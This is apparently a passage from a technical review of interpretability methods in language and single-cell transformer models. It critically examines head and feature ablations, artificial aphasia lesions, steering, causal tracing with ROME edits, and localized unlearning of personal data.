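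The test was to predict which genes change activity when an experimenter suppresses another gene. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Heads masked | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |

Masking regulatory heads caused no statistically significant loss, while masking 20 random heads caused a highly significant loss of 0.007, larger than any from masking regulatory heads. Masking regulatory heads did disturb the model, changing its output logits 23 times as much as masking the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant information is distributed redundantly over the network.

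Where the predictions were read out may explain much of this. The baseline of 0.704 matches the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13 alone. If the test used that layer's attention, changes to layer 14 could not have affected the score, because information in a transformer flows only forwards. Removing the MLP in layer 15, or those in layers 13 to 15, also left the score at exactly 0.704, which is expected if they all came after the readout. Regulatory information was concentrated in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have come too late to affect the score, while random heads were more likely to lie in earlier layers. This would also explain why masking the regulatory heads had such a large effect on the final logits. A fairer control would mask random heads in the same layers as the regulatory heads.

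Even if the readout came later, the result would not establish redundancy. The regulatory heads might be irrelevant to this test, which doesn't seem to require information about pairs of genes. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell scored 0.881, much better than the model's attention. Adding attention to a predictor based on such simple properties did not improve it.

### Testing damaged models for aphasia

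Accuracy scores measure how much a lesion harms a model but not how its language breaks down. Clinicians who treat aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, record symptoms such as missing function words or repeated phrases. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied this approach to five models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time, and gave the damaged models 20 prompts from an aphasia test. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each of the 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms.

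Damage to attention and damage to MLPs produced about the same number of symptoms, but in different proportions. MLP lesions led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention lesions had relatively more effect on fluency and word form. Averaged across all symptoms, the two profiles differed by 3.7 percentage points, about as much as increasing the severity of a lesion by one step. This difference is too small to diagnose individual lesions. A classifier given one lesion's symptoms correctly identified whether the lesion was in attention or an MLP about 55% of the time on models it was not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

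Many of the symptoms also appeared in intact models. On prompts that asked for a story or description, repetitive, formulaic and off-topic symptoms occurred at an average rate of 33.4% in lesioned models and 32.3% in intact ones. A symptom in a damaged model's output is therefore weak evidence about the lesion unless researchers know how often the intact model shows it.

The checklist could also miss severe damage. Removing all the key weights, which help determine where attention goes, from the early layers of one model shortened its responses by about 90%. Removing the same number of random weights did not change their length. But a local scorer found at least one symptom in 80% of responses after the targeted lesion and 83% after the random one. The symptom rate alone would have suggested that the location of the damage didn't matter.

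Information could remain decodable while the output deteriorated. The accuracy of simple linear probes changed by less than 2% after either type of lesion, though Roll and colleagues caution that the probes were coarse. More severe damage can reduce decodability. Classifiers trained to read sentence structure from the multilingual models did worse after the core lesion.

The symptom profiles also depend on the scorer. A second model, Gemma 4, agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of labels in a sample, but most symptoms are rare, so two scorers can agree often just by marking them absent. In another sample, both scorers' labels showed a similar-sized difference between attention and MLP lesions, but they differed on which symptoms accounted for it, and to some extent showed opposite patterns. A third scorer, Qwen, agreed with Gemini hardly more than chance. The finding that the two types of lesion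 differ is fairly robust, but claims about which symptoms each one causes are not.

The earlier *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) linked damage in models to recognized types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblance when they looked for it, but the overall patterns were very different. In a sample labelled by speech-language experts, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model texts.

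Lesions in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect on symptoms. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging any single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and damaging pairs of components did little. When Roll and colleagues removed a quarter of one type of MLP weight from several layers at once, 41% of responses fell into repetitive loops. This superadditive effect may come from layers that compensate for one another or from many small losses that together cross a threshold, but the experiment doesn't distinguish the two. Single-layer lesions can still impair models with more than a billion parameters. In a model with 3 billion, damaging one early MLP matrix reduced accuracy on a grammar test by 52.5 percentage points.

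### Searching for a lesion that produces a symptom

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the procedure by choosing a type of aphasia and searching for attention heads whose removal produces it. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a sandwich. They also included machine-generated gibberish so that the classifier would not mistake it for aphasic speech.

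The search has three steps:

1. Ablate each head alone and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives to the target type of aphasia.
2. Ablate heads together, adding them in that order, until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore heads one by one, or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. The same classifier guided the search and judged its success, which could have inflated the result, but human experts agreed with its labels on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

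In the median lesion, 83% of the heads could each undo the lesion when restored alone while the model read the prompt. The third step of the search largely guarantees this result. It stops only when restoring any remaining head would lower the probability to 0.5 or less, so every lesion ends up close to the threshold. The result is therefore little evidence that nearly every head is essential to a tightly connected circuit. The heads look decisive for the same reason as the seventeenth of the twenty equal features in the earlier example.

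Undoing a lesion also rarely restored normal language. After a single head was restored, the classifier labelled 80% of the answers gibberish and 13% normal speech. Removing random directions from the residual stream also undid 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions. Almost any further disturbance could move the text away from the target type, so these reversals provide little evidence about what the restored head does.

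On new prompts, the lesions caused general damage but almost never the intended type of aphasia. The lesioned models got a median of 4 out of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. Lesions chosen to imitate Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little meaning) produced the right type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. The two kinds of lesion overlapped, with a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion also in the larger one. It would therefore be a mistake to call these "Broca heads" or "Wernicke heads".

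Steering worked much better than lesioning on new prompts. The researchers averaged a model's activations on patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the resulting direction to the activations while the model wrote. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers with steering, compared with 1 of 139 with lesions in the same models. A direction in the residual stream can thus represent a style of speech that removing a small set of heads doesn't seem to produce.

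### Stroke patients as an outside check

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose using evidence from brain damage to check lesion studies of models. They argue that standard benchmarks can't show whether a component matters for language itself, whereas studies of stroke patients have linked particular language errors to particular brain areas.

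Researchers trained a statistical model to predict the location of a patient's brain damage from the kinds of errors the patient made, using data from 214 people for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They then added random noise to the weights of a language model with 13 billion parameters, one layer at a time, and recorded its errors on the same tasks. The statistical model predicted where a person who made those errors would have brain damage. Finally, the researchers compared each prediction with the actual damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar.

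The prediction resembled these patients' damage more than that of randomly chosen patients in 67% of the naming tests and 68% of the sentence tests. The average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences. Fridriksson and colleagues interpret the match as evidence that the structure of the model's errors is related to how language is organized in the brain.

The match between the predicted damage and the patients' damage may not depend on the language model, because the statistical model that made the predictions had learned from the same patients used for the comparison. It predicts the damage that typically goes with a set of errors, and patients with similar errors will tend to have that damage. An invented set of errors could therefore pass the same test. Running the procedure on invented errors would show how much of the match comes from the language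 model.

Even a successful version of this method would apply only to lesions that cause errors. Fridriksson and colleagues excluded cases in which the damaged model made almost no errors, so their method cannot test whether a component that seems unnecessary has a backup.

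## Removing single features and groups of features

An attention head or a layer can take part in many functions, so it is hard to predict what a model should lose without it. SAE features are a finer target. If a feature stands for one name, removing it should hurt only the answers that need that name. Munigety's name features in GPT-2 Small fit this pattern. The average loss of 0.67 logits occurred almost entirely in sentences where the removed feature's name was the right answer. Yet the model still answered 98% of sentences correctly after fifteen such features were removed.

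### Ten features for ten names

That result looks like evidence of backup, but the experiment hardly tested for it. The sentences used sixteen names, and the top ten features belonged to ten different names. When the right answer is "Mary", removing all ten takes away Mary's feature and nine others that barely matter to that sentence. The average loss should therefore be the loss from one feature times the chance that the right name is among the ten:

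$$0.67 \times \tfrac{10}{16} \approx 0.42 .$$

The measured loss was 0.39 logits, and removing five more features made no further difference. So the fifteen-feature ablation was close to a series of single ablations on different sentences, and a model with no backup could have given the same result.

A proper test would remove several features that support the same name. Three features outside the original ten are candidates. When Munigety tried eight new names, the most active feature was always one of these three, and the same one was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. If such shared features also respond to the original names, they could preserve a name after its own feature is removed.

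The effect of removing one feature also depended on the wording. Munigety changed the sentences to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the office, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features still fired nearly as strongly, but removing one caused an average loss of only 0.42 logits, compared with 0.89 in a new run on the original wording. For Sid's feature, the loss fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Someone who tested only the new wording might have concluded that Sid's feature did nothing.

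The most selective features were also not the most important. Sid's feature was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when Sid was the wrong one, and removing it caused a loss of 0.34 logits. Jane's feature had a ratio of only 19, but removing it caused a loss of 1.16 logits. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and loss was −0.56. With so few features this could be chance, but it gives no reason to expect the model to rely most on its most selective features.

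### Features for single words

Cho and colleagues catalogued 3.9 million features from six models and looked for those that respond to one word and its variants. They then removed about 26,600 of these, one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's word wherever the feature was active. For comparison, they removed other features with similar average activation from the same SAE.

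In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model and SAE, removing single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the controls did. But most of the effects were small. About half of the features were for ordinary nouns, and removing one of these lowered the logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the word's odds against any alternative with an unchanged logit by about 6%. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Removing a number feature lowered it by 0.52 on average. The measurements included places where the feature's word was not the correct continuation, so they don't show how much the model's performance depended on the feature.

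The effect of removing a feature also depended on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, removing a feature in the first quarter of the layers lowered the logit by 0.02 on average with one type of SAE, compared with 0.26 in the last quarter. Early removals disturbed the later layers more. This is consistent with later layers partly offsetting early damage, but early features may also have less to do with the final choice of word.

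Cho and colleagues call the features of one SAE family, LlamaScope, "locally redundant" because the word's rank among the model's candidates stayed within twice its original value in 96% to 98% of cases. They describe this as recovery, but they measured the rank at the same layer as the ablation, before any later component could respond. The high percentage therefore shows that little was lost, either because other features held the same information or because the removed feature had contributed little.

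LlamaScope was tested only on two models with 8 billion parameters, and GemmaScope and another SAE family mainly on Gemma models, so differences between LlamaScope and the rest could come from the models. A comparison of 627 matched pairs of features on the same Gemma models gives better evidence that the SAE matters, because the choice of SAE changed how much removing a feature disturbed later layers.

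### How losses grow with the number of features

Another experiment on Gemma-2-2B removed increasing numbers of features and tested the model on induction, in which it sees a random word A followed by B and must predict B when A appears again. With an SAE in place at layer 12 and no features removed, the model predicted B correctly on about 58% of 2,000 sequences. The experiment removed the features that responded most to repeated patterns compared with matched sequences.

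| Features removed | Accuracy lost, in points | Loss per additional feature |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| Top 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| Top 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Removing fifty random features lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the targeted features did contribute. Their contributions were spread thinly, and accuracy showed no sudden collapse that would suggest the removal of a last backup. But with the top fifty removed, the model could still do the task nearly half the time. The remaining accuracy depends on features ranked below the top fifty, on what the SAE failed to capture, or on other parts of the model.

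Other groups of features are far more important to their tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested three kinds of SAE at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were to copy a word from a random sequence, apply an arbitrary label, complete a made-up rule, and translate a word. For each task, the researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of examples, regardless of the words involved, and removed them together at the last token of the prompt. They used only examples that the intact model got right, so accuracy started at 100%.

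They also ran 20 matched controls for each group, in which they removed the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and strength. Each cell gives the number of features removed, the resulting accuracy and, in brackets, the average accuracy across the controls.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
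| Labels | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rules | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

The targeted losses range from 4.3 to 82.1 points and exceed the controls' average loss in all twelve cases. The controls were equally active, so the amount of activity removed can't alone explain the damage, which is specific to the selected groups.

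Unlike the fifteen name features, the members of these groups are active together on nearly every example of the task, so removing a group takes away several potentially useful features from the same answer. The accuracies do not show how the loss divides among the members. The nine TopK features for labels might each account for about nine points, or each might have almost no effect until the others are gone. Either way, a small effect from removing one feature would not imply a small effect from removing its group.

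The average effect of removing a feature can also be misleading by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found that removing the same feature in different prompts rarely moved the output in a consistent direction. If a removal raises the right answer's logit by 0.5 in half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest, the average effect is zero even though the removal changed the logit in every prompt.

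### More than a million effects in a model of cells

The most complete single-feature experiment used Geneformer, the transformer trained on gene activity. Masking its "regulatory" attention heads had not significantly changed its predictions, but removing features did change its output. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed 50 well-labelled features from layer 11, one at a time. The logits of genes that matched a feature's label fell by 0.116 on average, compared with 0.005 for other genes. A few very specific features account for much of this difference, since for the median feature the effect on matching genes was only 2.36 times the effect on other genes.

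Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed each of 4,065 features in layer 5 and recorded how features in layers 6, 11 and 17 responded. A response counted as an effect if the average change exceeded half a standard deviation and had the same direction in more than 70% of cells. This gave 1,393,850 effects, an average of about 343 per removed feature, and only eight of the removed features had none.

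Each removal used only 20 cells, so some of these effects could be due to chance. But *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reported similar numbers from an earlier trace with 200 cells. Removing a layer 5 feature affected about 62 features in layer 17 in the earlier trace and 63 in the exhaustive one.

Almost every feature therefore affects later processing in the model. This doesn't show that the model needs these features for its predictions, because a feature can change another feature without changing a prediction. The map also shows that ablating only features with a clear label would miss some of the most connected ones. Of the 20 features with the most effects, eight had no biological label, about the same share as among all 4,065.

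### Copies, chains and standard deviations

To see how features combine, Kendiukhov formed eight triplets, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. Seven triplets had three features from the same biological process, such as cell division. For each, Kendiukhov removed every combination of the three and measured the effect $d$ on features in layer 17, then compared the joint effect with the sum of the single effects:

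$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|} .$$

The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects averaged 0.59 for triplets of features from one process, compared with 0.74 for pairs. The joint effect was smaller than the sum for 94% of the 5,000 measured targets and larger for only seven. Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, with many features carrying copies of the same information.

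Backup would produce the opposite result, a ratio well above 1. A chain produces ratios below 1, and a complete chain gives 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets.

The observed ratios fit a partial chain. Suppose that A, B and C each contribute 1 to the target, but B gets three quarters of its activity from A, and C gets three quarters of its activity from B. Removing C lowers the target by 1. Removing B lowers it by 1.75, because C also loses three quarters of its contribution. Removing A lowers it by 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625, or 2.3125. These three effects add up to 5.0625, but removing all three features together lowers the target by only 3, so the ratio is 0.59. The average ratio for the three possible pairs is 0.74. I chose three quarters to match the observed ratio for pairs, and the triplet ratio follows without further adjustment.

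The earlier trace gives independent reason to suspect a chain. Removing a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduced a related feature in layer 5, and removing the layer 5 feature reduced a cell-division feature in layer 17. Removing the layer 0 feature also reduced the layer 17 feature. About 80% of the effects in that trace were reductions, which Kendiukhov took as a sign that features carry necessary rather than redundant information.

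The unit of measurement offers an even simpler explanation. The effect $d$ is an average change divided by a standard deviation, and the description of the earlier trace suggests that this is the standard deviation of the change across cells. Suppose that $n$ features make entirely separate contributions, each with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, that vary independently from cell to cell. The averages add up to $nm$, but the standard deviation of the total is only $\sqrt{n}\,s$. The ratio is then

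$$R = \frac{nm / (\sqrt{n}\,s)}{n \cdot m/s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets.

| How the features combine | Pairs | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Separate contributions, raw changes | 1 | 1 |
| Complete chain | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Partial chain | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Separate contributions, in standard deviations | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Measured in Geneformer | 0.74 | 0.59 |

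The ratios are therefore evidence against backup among these features, but they are consistent with both a partial chain and separate contributions. Reporting the raw changes and adding a control with triplets of unrelated features would help. The one triplet that mixed two processes, DNA damage and cell division, had a ratio of 0.56, no higher than the others, but those processes are closely related.

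### One concept, several features

Removing a single SAE feature sometimes has a small effect because of feature splitting, in which the SAE uses several features for what might reasonably be one. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, assume about 2.5 features per concept, based on published estimates of 1.5 to 3. If each feature covers a separate portion of the relevant inputs, removing one has its full effect on that portion and none elsewhere, so the average effect is 40% of the effect of removing them all. In that case, the model may still have a single direction for the concept and no backup.

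Absorption also hides effects, because removing a general feature does nothing on inputs where a more specific feature is active in its place. Researchers disagree about how common absorption is, partly because they measure it differently. On a task about the first letters of words, kubadvorak, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, found a rate of about 0.60 with a measure based on the directions of features. A measure based on ablation gave 0.011 when the model's accuracy was 53% and 0.030 when it was 97%. Ablation can reveal absorption only as far as the model can do the task, so a low rate may partly reflect a weak model.

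Retraining the SAE can also change the result of an ablation. In the induction experiment, removing the top fifty features caused losses of 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points with three dictionaries trained on the same language model from different random starts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with a suitable design, matched features from separate training runs can reach an average correlation of about 0.80. Even so, the induction result suggests that researchers should repeat an ablation with more than one dictionary.

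The function may also lie in the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. In Munigety's experiment this part was only 0.3% of the variance, so the surviving names were more likely in other features. Kendiukhov reports that it was 15% to 23% in Geneformer. A useful control would be to remove every feature and keep only this remainder. If the model could still do the task, failing to find the function among the features would be weak evidence about the model.

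Discarding the remainder doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces the activations with an imperfect copy, which may impair the model before any feature is removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* therefore kept the remainder when measuring accuracy. To compare the effects of single features on the logits, it used the imperfect copy both with and without each feature, so that only that feature differed.

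### What replaces the part, and at which token

The induction experiment also tested whether its best feature, which responds to the second occurrence of a word, depends on a particular attention head in the same layer. The result varied with the method of removing heads. Setting head 3 to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head, which suggested a simple circuit of one head and one feature. Replacing the head's output with its average instead raised the feature's activity by 7%, and no head changed it by more than about 14% under this method.

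The first result may only reflect that a zero is unlike the input the rest of the model usually receives from this head. The second is also limited, because the average came from the same induction sequences, all of which contained a repeated word. If head 3 helps to mark repetition, its average output may still contain much of that signal, which mean ablation would leave in place. Averaging over sequences with and without repeats would be a better test.

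Most SAE features are normally inactive, so setting them to zero is less of a problem. It is more of a problem for features that are active on at least 90% of a task's examples, because they are rarely zero. Matched controls help with these features because they are active about as often, so setting them to zero is about as unusual.

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of replacement. Subtracting a feature removes an amount proportional to its activation, so testing each feature where it fires most strongly favours large effects. Two SAEs may also be tested on different tokens as a result. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared six SAE variants, first at tokens selected separately for each and then at tokens common to all. In Gemma-3-1B, a result of 11.9% with separate tokens fell to 2.4% or 6.3% with common ones, depending on the selection rule. In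 Gemma-2-2B, the result with common tokens was 0.0% under both rules.

Removing a feature at one token may also have no effect because the same information is available at another token. Munigety removed name features only at the end of the sentence, in layer 9. The word "Mary" was still in its original place, and attention heads in later layers could copy it from there. Patching had identified a head in layer 10 that makes a small contribution this way. The model could therefore recover the name without a second copy at the end of the sentence.

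### Steering instead of removing

Danilov and colleagues avoided ablation for these reasons. They were looking for features that distinguish a chatbot's default assistant from the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour they had tied to it. They argue that ablation misses features that have substitutes, either in the same place or at other tokens, but that substitutes can't mask the effect of steering.

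This argument supports using steering to find out what a direction can do, but gives little support for using it to find out what the model needs, because a feature might produce a behaviour when strongly amplified but normally play no part in it. If steering a feature changes the behaviour and ablating it does not, other parts of the model may be compensating for its removal, or the model may not use the feature for that behaviour.

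Strong steering in random directions can also have consistent effects on text. Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice a feature's peak activation at every token and kept the features that consistently affected the text. When they ran the same test on 50 random directions at each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% passed, so passing is weak evidence that a feature is special.

The content of the effects is more informative. Most of the 86 random directions that passed had no coherent effect across different kinds of prompt, while about a quarter of the selected features had none. None of the 86 made the model behave more like its default assistant, but 15 of the 529 selected features did. If random directions had this effect as often as the selected features at each layer, the chance of finding none would be about 3%. This supports the claim that those features are specific, but doesn't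 show whether the model depends on them.

A clear label does not guarantee useful steering either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by how interpretable their features were and how well they steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs would steer better only about 65% of the time.

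## Whether knowledge can be removed where it seems to be stored

Ablating a feature changes a model's behaviour only while the researcher intervenes. To permanently stop a model from revealing someone's phone number, its developer has to change the weights. Researchers call this unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. If a few identifiable weights held the number, the developer could change those and leave the rest alone. The best-known way to look for such weights is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to locate facts in language models.

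### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
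3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher copies the saved activation for one token $t$ at one layer $\ell$ back into the model and lets the later layers respond.

The tracing effect is the probability that the restoration recovers:

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, } t \text{ and } \ell \text{ restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so a peak at one layer reflects the effect of the whole group. Averaged over many facts, the largest effects came from MLPs in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that these MLPs store the facts, and designed ROME, an editing method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix in that range. By default, ROME edits layer 6 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

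Restoring a layer's activation can recover a fact that the layer doesn't store. Recovery shows that the activation carries enough information for the later layers to produce the answer, but that information may have come from somewhere else. Suppose layer 3 looks up the city and layer 10 only converts it into the form the output needs. Restoring layer 10 brings back "Seattle", although layer 10 would be no help with a fact that layer 3 had never learned. Restoration can also reveal backups that single ablations miss, because restoring either of two layers that back each other up recovers the answer.

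### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace each right answer with a false one, trying several layers for each fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

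This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME achieved on average 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result was similar for three other editing methods and for other goals, including erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2%.

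Inserting a false answer is more like steering than like a lesion, since a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to do so. An example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with overriding. When GPT2-XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (for South Africa) normally becomes the top candidate at about layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit seems to have given the model a new, earlier route to an answer instead of correcting the old one.

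The traced layer can also change with the wording. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with a prompt that ended "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These few examples come from a demonstration of a software tool, so they don't show how common the problem is. Because the weights were the same for every prompt, either several layers store the fact or the traced layer depends partly on how the model processes the sentence.

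### Unlearning in the right region and in a random one

Editing is only one of the ways to remove knowledge. *EvoMU* (2026) distinguishes it from methods that block access to the knowledge without changing the model, and from methods that train the model further, which it reports as the best performing. Further training usually combines two goals. One simple version, gradient difference, updates the weights $\theta$ by

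$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m \odot \nabla_\theta \big( \alpha L_{\text{retain}} - \gamma L_{\text{forget}} \big),$$

where each $L$ is the usual training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. The update therefore makes the text to be forgotten less likely and the text to be retained more likely. The constants $\eta$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the step size and the balance between the goals. The mask $m$ is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for weights that stay frozen. Ordinary unlearning leaves every weight free, while localized unlearning frees only the weights that a localization method has picked out.

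*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared three localization methods with random choice. The tests used questions about invented authors, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each method chose 10% of a model's value vectors, the lists of numbers that individual MLP units add to the residual stream. In both models, unlearning in a random 10% gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining than any of the three methods did.

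The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones. They trained each model on the authors it should keep, then trained it on the remaining authors while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. Finally, they tried to make it forget the remaining authors by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%. The choice of vectors made no significant difference across four unlearning methods and both models (every p-value was above 0.3). The average gap between the two conditions was at most 0.018 on a trade-off score that ranged from 0.44 to 0.64.

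Unlearning can suppress an answer by changing vectors other than those that store it. An MLP's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation. Suppose that training on an author added 3 to the right answer's logit through one vector. If unlearning changes another vector, active on the same question, so that it contributes −3, the logit returns to its old value although the first vector has not changed. In a further test that supports this explanation, Lee and colleagues trained the models to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the authors. Updating random vectors produced about as good a match as updating the vectors that stored the knowledge.

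All the scores in this experiment came from the models' answers, so they could not show whether unlearning had deleted a fact or cancelled it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should examine a model's parameters as well as its behaviour.

### Personal data in known weights

For *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues took two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and continued training them on general text mixed with personal data about 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text could change all the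 weights. Three of the groups contained the people whose data was to be forgotten, so the target was 15% of the eligible weights.

They then tried to remove four kinds of data with three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits MLPs in layers 4 to 8, a choice based on earlier causal tracing. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to update. SimNPO can update the whole model, and its updates against an answer get weaker as that answer becomes less likely. A fourth method, OracleGrad, applied gradient difference with the true mask, so it could change only the target weights.

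The location score is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight ranks above a randomly chosen non-target weight on a measure of how unlearning changed it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues tried several measures and reported the one that gave each method its best score. AlphaEdit and MemFlex never scored above 0.501. The table compares SimNPO with OracleGrad. "Still recalled" is the percentage of tokens that the model still predicted correctly in the answers it was meant to forget.

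| Model and data | Location score, SimNPO | Location score, OracleGrad | Still recalled, SimNPO | Still recalled, OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, email address | 0.515 | 0.915 | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 1B, phone number | 0.515 | 0.914 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 1B, birth city | 0.516 | 0.913 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 1B, driver's licence | 0.516 | 0.914 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 7B, email address | 0.512 | 0.911 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
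| 7B, phone number | 0.512 | 0.911 | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| 7B, birth city | 0.513 | 0.911 | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| 7B, driver's licence | 0.516 | 0.910 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The location scores hardly vary with the kind of data or the size of the model. The forgetting results are more mixed. OracleGrad removed more than SimNPO in six of the eight cases but less for phone numbers. Its clearest advantage was its smaller side effects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score by 25 to 31 percentage points, whereas OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

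To test durability, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the data of other fictional people, then repeatedly prompted them for the forgotten data. OracleGrad leaked the email addresses of the fewest people, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and the other two methods leaked a lot. But SimNPO withstood the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licences. Precise unlearning was therefore more durable for only some of the data.

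### A scattered target and a missing control

The experiment's design nearly guarantees scores near 0.5 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, so these scores are weaker evidence against localization than they appear. Both methods choose whole layers or modules. Because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the target at random over individual weights, every large module contains about the same 15% share of it, and no choice of module is better than another. A method could beat chance only by changing the target weights more than their neighbours in the same matrix. Boglioni and colleagues checked for this within the modules that the two methods can edit and found no improvement.

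They had also tried masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorized about equally well with these. Unlearning tests on those models would evaluate module-level methods more fairly.

More importantly, training confined the personal data to chosen weights. The experiment shows that current methods miss a known storage location, but not that ordinary knowledge has one. There is some reason to doubt that it does, at least in so few weights. Models that could use all their weights memorized more of the personal data than the masked models did, and masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights were too small for reliable memorization. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage in ordinary models may not be very localized.

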